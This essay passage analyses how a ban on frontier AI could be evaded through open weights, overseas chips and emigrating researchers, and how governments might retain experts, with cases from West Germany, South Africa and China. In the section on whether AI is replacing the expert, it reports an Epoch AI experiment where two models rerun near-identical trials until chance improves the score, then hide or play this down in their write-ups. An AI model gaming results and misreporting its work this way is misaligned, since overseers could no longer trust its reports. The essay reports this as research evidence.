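A state outside the ban can also download an existing model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough chips can then run or modify those models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the best such model does about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If the lag is similar in other fields, the state could start about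 half a year behind the frontier without recruiting anyone.

Recruits could help with the missing half-year, because companies keep many of their methods secret. The non-profit METR examined Anthropic's internal data, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An employee who left Anthropic would probably remember some of that information.

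### Chips and power in possible host states

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. According to Epoch AI figures in a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and its share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

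*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a unit of measurement. Combining the two estimates gives China about 2 million and leaves about 3.6 million for everyone else.

If only the United States imposed a ban, researchers who went to China would find plenty of chips, though many fewer than they were used to. Only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres built or under construction are in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). One of China's showpieces, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's chips, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

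If both countries joined the ban, the remaining hosts would have less, but several have large plans. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists the announced data-centre projects of a gigawatt (GW) or more outside the United States, China and Europe:

| Country | Announced capacity |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
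| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

If each chip draws about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, one percent of the Emirates' planned capacity would power 25,000 chips. Under the assumptions above, these could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 200 times the draft treaty's limit, in 100 days.

Announced projects often arrive late or not at all, though the Emirates have a better record than most countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) rank the Emirates alongside the United States as the most competitive places for data centres, largely because big projects move fastest there. They estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

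Under a ban, the Emirates would probably have more trouble getting chips than electricity. States that joined the ban could refuse to sell them new chips but could not easily recover the ones already there, which would keep working for some years. A host's computing power when the ban began would therefore matter more than what it planned to add.

Refusing to sell would not stop every chip either. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. At a guessed price of $50,000 each, that is 60,000 chips, more than twice as many as in the Emirati example. But $3 billion is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars companies spend on AI hardware each year.

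### The November 2026 chip rule

Chinese companies also legally used chips they could not import by renting them in other countries. A January 2026 rule in the US Federal Register requires applicants for certain chip export licences to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. A stricter rule, which came into force on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Members of a ban could restrict remote access to chips in a similar way for a state outside it.

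The Business Times reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, usually makes a major release every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters (a measure of size) in November, but the new rule could delay the launch into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

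Moonshot's case suggests that skilled people are not enough. The company has a proven team and a founder who returned from the United States, but it expects to work at half its usual pace or less without rented chips.

How many recruits could make up for that depends on how much extra research labour speeds up progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace. If hiring more researchers had the same effect as speeding them up, Moonshot would need about 670 more, on top of the 168 credited on Kimi K2, to double its pace.

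But this evidence is only a few weeks old and consists of forecasts from unnamed people. Z.AI's delay was also partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. And Moonshot expects to slow its releases, but not to stop them.

### Whether better algorithms could replace the missing chips

Four days after the rule came into force, Z.AI released a different model, GLM-5.4. It has 750 billion parameters, but the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. A team short of chips has a strong reason to look for savings like this, and emigrants who were good at finding them could gradually weaken the chip barrier.

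How quickly a host state could make up for a shortage of chips depends on how fast its researchers reduce the computation required. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a host with a tenth of the chips it needed would close the gap in about two years. But the whole field achieved that rate, with thousands of researchers who read one another's papers and had large clusters for experiments. If a ban ended most of this work and the host could reduce its needs by only a factor of 1.3 a year, closing the same gap would take almost nine years.

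It is harder to say whether a small team could improve algorithms without large experiments. Ideas that help a small model sometimes do nothing for a big one, and a team without many chips cannot check. But some methods take little compute to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on inventing better ways to improve an already trained model. Each attempt had a budget of 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars. Under the assumptions used above, that is around 10²² FLOP in total, about the level at which the draft treaty would begin to require approval for a single run.

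Estimates of how much labour alone can achieve vary widely. Redwood Research's writer thinks that speeding up researchers fivefold would double the pace of progress, and believes the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that doubling it would take a speed-up of about eightfold. Anthropic's estimate comes to about fortyfold. A higher figure means that progress depends more on something besides labour, presumably computing power for experiments. Anthropic has the best view of its own experiments, but Redwood's writer is very sceptical of its figure.

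Past data cannot easily settle this, because the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Researchers were therefore running much bigger experiments in the same years that algorithms improved. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill say they think the data behind the whole debate is shakier than most people realise, and they recommend experiments to improve it. One obvious experiment would be to give similar teams very different numbers of chips and compare what they discover.

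### Whether AI is replacing the expert

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the figure was 1 percent in March, that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, and that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from AI's help.

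The results of Epoch AI's experiment were less impressive. Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Fable's did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then hid or played this down in their write-ups. Newer models that probably remembered the human method from their training data still failed to match it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out a good idea as well as in coming up with one.

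These findings are compatible because research includes many kinds of work. An agent can lead a task with a clear measure of success and still be unable to choose a promising direction and pursue it. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar distinction between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is very confident about further gains in engineering, but he writes in his newsletter Import AI that the evidence for big new scientific insights is thin. Epoch AI tested only one research problem, and AI has improved since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models' research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

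A state that already holds a capable model therefore needs fewer junior recruits, but it still needs someone who can tell when the agents are wrong. A team of beginners might have believed Fable's claim that it had succeeded and spent months of scarce chip time on a useless method. An experienced researcher would be more likely to notice the repeated runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

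This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go at most 1.33 times as fast. If AI did nine-tenths, the project could go ten times as fast, and each person who could do the remaining tenth well would be worth far more than before.

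An emigrant's value might therefore rise at first, then collapse once AI could also do the last tenth of the work. Which period the ban's members faced would depend on when the ban began. If it began before AI could do research by itself, human judgement would stay scarce for as long as the ban held. If it began afterwards, a state outside the ban with a copy of such a model would need chips much more than researchers, and controls on people would do little good.

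### Ten, one hundred and five hundred leavers

A worked case can show how people and chips combine. Imagine a host with 100 capable engineers and a tenth of the chips that some forbidden model would take today. It has to reduce the necessary computation tenfold. The assumptions are all rough:

- The field before the ban had 5,000 researchers and reduced the necessary computation threefold each year.
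- Five times as many researchers make progress twice as fast, as in Redwood Research's guess.
- The companies' unpublished methods are worth a 1.8-fold saving. This is what a threefold yearly rate comes to over a lag of six or seven months.
- Each leaver has a 10 percent chance of knowing any particular unpublished method, so ten leavers know about 65 percent of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a hundred know practically all.

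If a hundred researchers leave for the host state, for example, it will have 200, or 4 percent as many as the field had before the ban. They progress at a quarter of the field's old pace, which cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.32 each year. Their unpublished methods immediately shrink the tenfold gap to 5.6-fold, and closing the rest takes about six years.

| Leavers | Years if small experiments are enough | Years if progress also needs large experiments |
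|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42 |
| 10 | 9 | 34 |
| 100 | 6 | 23 |
| 500 | 4 | 14 |

The last column assumes that progress depends on both researchers and computing power, so that the host would need five times as much of each to progress five times as fast. It also assumes that the host has a tenth of the computing power that the field used for experiments.

In the middle column, the first ten researchers to leave save about twelve weeks each, mostly because of what they already know. The last four hundred bring no new secrets and save about two days each. Similarly, German V-2 specialists were most clearly useful for passing on an existing design. A government that lost ten well-informed people would already have suffered much of the damage that secrets could do, but it would still have good reason to keep the other 490.

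Whether large experiments are needed affects the wait even more than the number of departing researchers does. Needing them makes every wait almost four times as long, while going from no departures to five hundred cuts the wait to about a third. For a ban intended to last ten years, five hundred departures would be disastrous if small experiments were enough, but perhaps tolerable if large ones were needed.

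The case probably overstates what large numbers of people can do, because Redwood Research's guess is about faster researchers rather than more of them, and a bigger team spends more time coordinating. The case also treats the host's supply of chips as fixed, but a host that could buy ten times as many would not have to wait for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

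AI agents could also shorten the wait. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog, reports Anthropic's view that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If agents gave the host's own engineers the same boost, the host would need only about four years in the middle column without recruiting anyone, roughly as long as with five hundred leavers and no agents. But the agents would need the same scarce chips as the host's experiments.

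## Incentives that could keep AI researchers

If the first ten well-informed people to leave would cause much of the damage, a government enforcing a ban would need to persuade particular experts to stay, many of whom are used to very high pay and ambitious work. No government has tried paying AI researchers to stop. But in the 1960s West Germany tried to bring its rocket engineers home from Egypt, and in 1995 South Africa gave a job to the former head of its chemical and biological weapons programme, partly to keep him away from Libya.

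### German rocket engineers in Egypt

After the 1956 war with Israel, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, decided that missiles could give his country a military balance. According to Riegler (2014), in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“*, advertisements appeared in German and Austrian newspapers in the summer of 1958, and an arms dealer's companies recruited up to 600 specialists. Most of them built jet fighters. Wolfgang Pilz, who came to lead the rocket group, said the group never had more than 20 Germans.

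West Germany's own restrictions helped Egypt's recruiters. Even after the Allied bans on aircraft work ended, the country was still bound by its agreement not to build missiles with a range above 32 kilometres, while Egypt wanted one that could fly 560 kilometres.

Most of the rocket researchers came from an institute in Stuttgart that the engineer Eugen Sänger had founded in 1954. It had too many funders and nobody clearly in charge, which made Egypt attractive. Ferdinand Brandner, the Austrian who led the work on jet engines, had just become technical director of Austrian Airlines when Egypt approached him. The Egyptian job made him a millionaire, but he wrote in his memoirs that his group's only motive was enthusiasm for a large task that finally matched their abilities. The magazine Der Spiegel reported in 1963 that a minority of the Germans saw Nasser as continuing Hitler's fight against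 the Jews. A well-paid job at home might satisfy someone who had gone for the money, but it would do little for those who had gone for the work or for ideological reasons.

West Germany first tried to get the rocket researchers back by threatening their jobs. In 1961 the transport minister, whose ministry subsidised the Stuttgart institute, demanded that it dismiss everyone involved with Egypt. This worked on Sänger, the most eminent of them, who had the best prospects in Germany. He gave up his work in Cairo and later received a new professorship of space technology in West Berlin. But the threat removed his colleagues' main reason to return, and they moved to Cairo for good.

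After Egypt tested and paraded its missiles in July 1962, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, began a violent campaign against the rocket programme called Operation Damocles. Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the programme, disappeared in September. In November a parcel bomb injured Pilz's secretary, and another killed five Egyptian workers at the rocket factory. In early 1963 a gunman tried and failed to kill a guidance expert, and Swiss police arrested two agents who had threatened the daughter of another guidance expert, Paul Goercke. The arrests caused a scandal, and Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, ended the campaign.

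According to later reports, Pilz's contract ran until the summer of 1964, and about 500 Germans were still working on Egyptian weapons that autumn. This contradicts some accounts that intimidation and diplomacy had driven the scientists out by the end of 1963. The attacks may have put off some recruits, but nobody counted the people who turned Egypt down.

West German politicians meanwhile debated a law to deter scientists from working for Egypt. In March 1963 Hans Globke, the head of the chancellor's office, told officials that the constitution practically ruled one out, and suggested finding the scientists other work. Two months later parliament dropped a plan to make an existing ban on producing certain weapons also cover Germans abroad, because leading members doubted it would work, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's news report *Bonn Drops Plans to Deter German Scientists from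 Working for Egypt* (1963). Riegler adds that the Foreign Office feared Arab states would retaliate by recognising East Germany. West German officials also expected Nasser to replace the engineers with others from the Soviet bloc.

The West German government then considered ordering the engineers home from Egypt and prosecuting those who refused. In JTA's *Bonn Still Studying Possibility of Recalling Scientists from Egypt*, a spokesman conceded that this would not affect anyone who never planned to return. It might influence those who did, so the effect of a recall law would depend on how much the engineers wanted to live in West Germany again.

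### The jobs West Germany offered

By late 1964 Globke's idea seemed to be having some effect. JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* carried unconfirmed reports that West Germany and other Western governments were quietly offering the engineers high-paying jobs elsewhere. Two of about ten rocket scientists had left, and about 120 engineers and skilled workers, 60 percent of the staff at an aircraft-body factory, had given notice. Junkers, an aircraft maker in Munich, said it had also hired several missile experts who did not want to extend their Egyptian contracts, according to JTA's *German Aircraft Makers Say Scientists in Egypt Seek Return Home*.

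These jobs let people continue in roughly the same line of work. Heinrich Gronau, who had directed work on Egypt's jets, took charge of a section at a West German space research society. But JTA's *German Scientist Says Bonn Knew Its Men Were Aiding Nasser Jet Program* reports his claim that the West German government had earlier urged technicians to stay in Egypt when they wanted to come home. If he was right, the government had at first made the problem worse, perhaps for the same diplomatic reasons that stopped the law.

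Egypt found replacements for German rocket experts who left. JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reports that more than 120 German technicians and engineers arrived in the weeks after early December 1964, including a group of 30 from Stuttgart, so the total number of Germans rose. When Goercke and at least four other rocket experts left, the government also approved foreign currency to expand the work of those who remained, according to JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*.

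Egypt could not keep the German scientists working on its rockets. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* reports at least 80 returns in five months, around the time West Germany decided to establish relations with Israel in 1965. It attributes them to low morale after that decision, Egypt's shortage of hard currency for salaries, and financial inducements from the German government and industry. Pilz refused to renew his contract and left Cairo secretly, after which no German held a senior post in the missile programme (JTA's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them*). By 1967 the programme had stalled, and Egypt bought Soviet missiles instead.

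The job offers probably helped, but nobody can separate their effect from that of Egypt's money troubles. They were also well timed, since many of the engineers' contracts were about to expire. A Gulf state that recruited AI researchers would be much less likely to run out of money, but it might have more trouble replacing people who left. West Germany had plenty of aircraft technicians, while only a few hundred people may be critical to building a frontier model.

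### Wouter Basson and Libya

South Africa's apartheid government began Project Coast, its secret chemical and biological weapons programme, in 1981. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that only the programme's head, Wouter Basson, an army officer and cardiologist, understood all of it (reproduced in Gould and Folb, *Project Coast*, 2002). President F. W. de Klerk dismissed him after an inquiry into covert military operations. The army let him go in March 1993 but immediately rehired him for a year to close the programme down, after which he had no military job.

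By then Basson was travelling to Libya, where he advised on a railway and on building hospitals. In April 1994 the American and British ambassadors told de Klerk they feared that Libya might obtain South Africa's weapons knowledge or recruit its scientists. They raised this again with Nelson Mandela's new government in January 1995. Princeton Lyman, the American ambassador, recalled that Basson's travels were the hardest issue to settle. The two sides agreed that the army should take him back as a cardiologist, which Lyman called "the only recourse that appeared practical at the time".

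Basson was back in the army by the end of 1995. In 1997 the cabinet secretary, Jakes Gerwel, gave the official explanation that the government wanted to "maintain control over his activities and movement" and to keep his specialist knowledge, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Chemical Chronology* (2005).

Basson still had contact with Libya after taking the job. In January 1997 he flew to Namibia, visited the Libyan embassy and reportedly met Libyan and former East German agents. Within about a week, South African police arrested him on suspicion of selling Ecstasy. They then found trunks full of Project Coast documents at a friend's house, although the army had supposedly destroyed the programme's papers years earlier. A court acquitted Basson of every charge in 2002 and accepted that he had believed the papers were gone. Still, the government had employed him for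 more than a year without securing the documents, which might have been as useful to Libya as Basson himself.

Burger (2001), in *A Libyan connection?*, writes that prosecutors found evidence only of commercial trips by Basson to Libya after his dismissal, for projects such as a heart hospital and a cigarette factory. The job may have kept him from selling secrets, or he may never have meant to sell any. The same uncertainty applies to the ISTC, the main programme for Soviet weapons scientists.

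Rehiring him cost the state little more than a doctor's salary, but it protected against only one person. Some time after 1993 an intermediary introduced Jan Lourens, who had worked on Project Coast, to a Syrian looking for documents or skills. Lourens brought in a colleague, André Immelman, and the two met a small group of Syrians, including a serving general and a retired one. They discussed going to Syria to evaluate its laboratories. Nothing came of the meeting, but a former official of South Africa's intelligence agency told Gould and Folb that the agency had not known about it.

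Winding up the programme also benefited company insiders more than its scientists. Air University's *The Rollback of South Africa's Chemical* reports that when the government privatised Project Coast's companies, insiders who had invested as little as 350,000 rand obtained state assets worth more than 50 million. Scientists and researchers lost their jobs. If a government compensated AI companies for a ban and trusted them to look after their staff, shareholders could keep most of the money.

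### Replacing salaries and shares

The simplest way to keep AI researchers is to go on paying their salaries. This addresses the fear of losing income, and some people would consider it fair, since the state would have closed a lawful profession. But most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose 5,000 researchers receive $1 million a year each, and 500 of them would otherwise have joined a state outside the ban. If the payments persuade half of those 500 to stay, the government spends $5 billion a year to keep 250 people, or $20 million a year for each.

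The home government could save money by paying only researchers with foreign offers, but then every researcher would have a reason to get one. Meta, after all, roughly doubled its offer to Matt Deitke when he refused the first one. If the government paid $20 million a year to each researcher with a foreign offer, and all 5,000 obtained one, it would spend $100 billion a year.

A better method would be to set the amounts in advance according to what each person knows, for example from her role in training past models, and to refuse to negotiate. The list of amounts would have to be secret, because it would rank the most valuable researchers and a foreign recruiter could use it to decide whom to approach.

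Salaries are only part of what researchers would lose. Companies usually give staff shares that vest over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives some up. A ban on better models could make those shares nearly worthless and remove one of the strongest reasons researchers have to stay. In a hypothetical case where 5,000 researchers held an average of $10 million in shares each and a ban cut their value by 80 percent, full compensation would cost $40 billion. Replacing the lost share value could then cost more than several years of salaries.

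Compensation for shares would address staff's sense of having been robbed, and it would reach long-serving employees who know a company's methods. But the amount would depend more on a person's wealth in shares than on the risk posed by their emigrating. An early employee who now manages offices might receive more than a recent recruit who knows how to train the next model. Recipients paid all at once could also take the money and emigrate.

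### Permitted work and computing power

Replacement work is meant for people who would be miserable on a pension. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, someone who joined a frontier company to cure diseases could still legally pursue part of that goal. West Germany offered its rocket engineers something similar, though they could stay closer to their old field than an AI researcher could under a ban.

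Safety research would appeal to people who worry about what they were building. Many of them would have stayed anyway, so its effect on departures might be small. Safety research is also hard to separate from forbidden work, because learning why a model makes certain mistakes may also show how to train a better one. Funding for safety could therefore attract people who mainly want to continue their old research under a new name.

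Both kinds of work need chips, and researchers who can't run experiments may lose interest in a permitted job even if it pays very well. Giving 500 researchers enough computing power each year for a training run at the treaty's upper limit would cost about $1 billion at the rental prices used in the previous section. Rental prices might fall after a ban, because companies would no longer need their chips for frontier training.

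Researchers could instead have their own small clusters. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. These would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit. A week of computing is enough to test some ideas for making training more efficient, and the grant recipients would be unusually good at coming up with such ideas. A government would do better to offer them time on monitored machines, though inspectors would still have to judge each experiment's purpose.

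### Prestige and the right to remain

Some researchers will care more about their standing among colleagues than about money. Sänger got a professorship, and a government could offer researchers chairs, prizes and laboratories named after them. It could also ask leading researchers to help decide what to forbid. Scher and colleagues point to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A scientist who helps write the rules may take pride in them, though she might also write them to spare her own field.

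Honours from the state are worth little if other researchers despise the people who receive them. Some scientists who testified about Project Coast found colleagues reluctant to work with them. If the stigma that MIRI wants to attach to building superintelligence spread to everyone who had worked at a frontier company, it would damage their careers at home and make foreign laboratories seem more welcoming.

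The right to stay may matter more to foreign staff than any other incentive. An American H-1B visa depends on having an employer, so closing a laboratory could force some of its researchers to leave the country just when the government wants them to stay. Granting them and their families permanent residence would remove this pressure at almost no cost. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, which offered up to 750 American visas to scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology, is a rough precedent.

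Residence rights can fail in two ways. If people expect them, some will take jobs at frontier companies just before a ban to qualify. And if the government can withdraw them whenever it suspects a breach of their conditions, researchers of Chinese origin who remember the China Initiative may see them as a threat. It would be safer to grant residence unconditionally and attach the conditions to payments instead.

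### Payments that depend on compliance

Researchers have a reason to follow the rules if breaking them means forfeiting a payment. Suppose a government adds $500,000 to a researcher's account each year and releases the total after ten years. If she leaves after the first year, she loses only the $500,000 she has already earned. If the government instead credits her with the full $5 million on the first day and still releases it after ten years, she has $5 million to lose from the start. For 5,000 people, either version costs $25 billion over the decade, ignoring interest and forfeits. Crediting the full amount at the start gives her a stronger reason to stay in the early months, which matters if foreign recruiters move as quickly as North Korea's did after the Soviet collapse.

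Neither version gives a researcher a financial reason to stay once she has been paid in full. A ban would also halt much of the field's progress, so her knowledge of the last frontier models might still be valuable ten years later. Payments would therefore have to continue for about as long as the ban did, perhaps in overlapping instalments so that she always had money to lose by leaving. She would also have to believe that a future parliament wouldn't cancel the payments, which would be easier if an independent trust already held the money.

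Conditional payments deter open emigration better than they deter secret work for foreign laboratories. The government would notice if a researcher moved to Abu Dhabi. If she stayed at home and secretly advised a foreign laboratory, she might have a 10 percent chance of being caught each year. With $5 million at stake, her expected loss in the first year would be $500,000. A rich foreign employer could easily cover that, just as companies often compensate new staff for the shares they give up by changing jobs.

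The government would also have to decide who qualifies. Paying even $200,000 a year to each of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would cost $14 billion annually. If anyone who learns to build frontier models can join the scheme, the payments would also encourage more people to learn. Closing the list on the day a ban was first proposed would remove most of that incentive, but a gifted student who learned the same methods two years later would get nothing for staying.

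### A budget and a bidding war

The table assumes that 5,000 people are worth paying, that 500 of them are critical and that the government can identify them. It leaves out research grants, administration and compensation for shares. For scale, it compares each total with the combined capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026, which was at most about $740 billion according to figures Fortune published in October.

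| Annual payments | Cost per year | Share of $740 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to all 5,000 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| $20 million to the critical 500 only | $10 billion | 1.4% |
| $20 million to 500, $1 million to the other 4,500 | $14.5 billion | 2.0% |
| $62.5 million to 500 (Meta's offer to Deitke, per year), $1 million to 4,500 | $35.8 billion | 4.8% |
| $100 million to 500, $1 million to 4,500 | $54.5 billion | 7.4% |

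The United States and China together could afford any of these sums. But the comparison with the $740 billion makes the scheme look easier to fund than it is, because companies are spending that money in the hope of profits from better AI. A ban would remove much of that hope, and the payments would probably have to come from taxes. Voters might object to paying a researcher $20 million a year not to work when laid-off call centre staff get only unemployment benefit.

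A foreign state has a large advantage in bidding for researchers because it can choose whom to hire. Suppose a state outside the ban wants 50 of the critical 500 and offers them $50 million a year each, at a total cost of $2.5 billion a year. The home government doesn't know which 50 the foreign state will approach, so matching the offer means paying all 500, at a cost of $25 billion a year. If the foreign state doubles its bid, it pays another $2.5 billion a year and the home government another $25 billion. The foreign state pays only for offers that researchers accept, so it could even drain its rivals' budgets by making offers it expected most researchers to refuse.

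The home government could offer less than the host, because most people would accept lower pay to stay near their friends in a country where they know the language. If the critical researchers would each give up $20 million a year to avoid moving, $30 million would be enough to compete with an offer of $50 million, and the bill would fall to $15 billion. That is still six times what the host pays. A very rich host could outbid the home government, and members of a ban might spend less by keeping chips from the host instead.

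### Researchers who believe in the work

Money may have little effect on someone who believes that advanced AI will end disease, or that building it is the most important thing anyone will ever do. In the decision rule from the first section, such a person puts an enormous value on continuing the work. She may also be rich already, so another $20 million would hardly change how she lives. Deitke refused Meta's first offer of about $125 million, which could have been a negotiating tactic but also shows that a researcher can afford to wait.

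A government might persuade some believers to stay by promising them a place in any project it later authorised, if researchers found a way to build advanced AI safely. They would then have a reason to stay in good standing, because leaving would mean giving up the work they cared about most. But the promise would be convincing only if the ban looked temporary. It would also create a group of influential people who had kept up their skills for the project and stood to gain from ending the ban early.

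Even a very successful scheme would probably fail to keep a few researchers. If 5 percent of the critical 500 left no matter how much the government paid, those 25 people would together know about 93 percent of the companies' unpublished methods, under the previous section's assumptions. Generous pay could keep the foreign team small, but it would do much less to keep those methods from reaching it.

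## Limits on leaving and pressure on host states

A government that cannot pay every critical researcher to stay can forbid some to leave, prosecute researchers for what they do abroad, or pressure the states that might hire them. China began restricting the travel of its leading AI staff in 2025. These restrictions are the closest thing to a test of exit controls on AI researchers, although China isn't enforcing a ban on AI development.

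### China's exit controls

Only one of the measures comes from a published legal text. The rest are known from press reports, most of which rely on anonymous sources.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek researchers hand over their passports | Unnamed insiders |
| March 2025 | Officials advise AI leaders not to visit the United States | Press report |
| March 2026 | Officials bar two founders of the company Manus from leaving | Unnamed sources |
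| May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private firms need approval to travel | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology export rules | Official text |
| 28 September 2026 | Some of their relatives need approval too | Unnamed sources |

The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* left open whether the company or the state had ordered the restrictions. NDTV, citing The Information, wrote that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding employees' passports. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* attributed the advice about travel to the United States to officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province. They reportedly feared that experts might reveal China's progress, or that the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations.

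China tightened its travel controls in 2026. According to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, government agencies told some founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed permission before any trip abroad. Previously, some private-sector engineers only had to report their travel. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state firms, but extending these limits to private companies was new. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. A government enforcing an AI ban would need a similar list of people.

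The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. A week later, MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) reported that the exit and entry administration of the Ministry of Public Security had issued the measures.

China's State Council published the regulation on 31 July, and Sinocism has translated it as *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Exit bans on the article's other two grounds last from six months to three years, but this one has no fixed limit (Zhou, *China's new exit and entry regulation*, 2026). Under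 Article 6, officials must normally give the person written reasons and tell her how to appeal. They need not do so if telling her could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might first learn of the ban at the airport.

The regulation does not seem to create the approval list that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, write that it creates no new exit-approval system and that officials may not stop someone merely because of her job or employer. On their reading, the regulation punishes people who have broken a rule, unlike the reported list, which restricts people who have done nothing wrong. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), the Japanese trade-security body CISTEC reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said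 that outsiders will know how China uses the rules only once there are cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Two weeks after the regulation took effect, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays the report, adds that officials plan to expand the list. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that the measure isn't a complete travel ban and may not cover the families of everyone listed. A rule like this would let a researcher attend a conference abroad while giving her a strong reason to come back.

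### The Manus founders

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore in 2025, before most of these controls existed. That December, Meta agreed to buy it, for more than $2 billion according to a press report cited by Fortune (2025).

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. The Next Web (2026) reports that the agency found breaches of both investment and technology export rules, despite the company's move to Singapore. Meta began shutting the product down on its side, and by August Manus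 was becoming independent again.

China had no police in Singapore, so its power over the founders depended on their going to Beijing. Their reasons for going are not public, but people in their position often have relatives, property or former colleagues in China. Founders summoned in future will know what happened to Xiao and Ji and may stay away, so an exit control used this way could work well the first time but discourage emigrants from ever returning.

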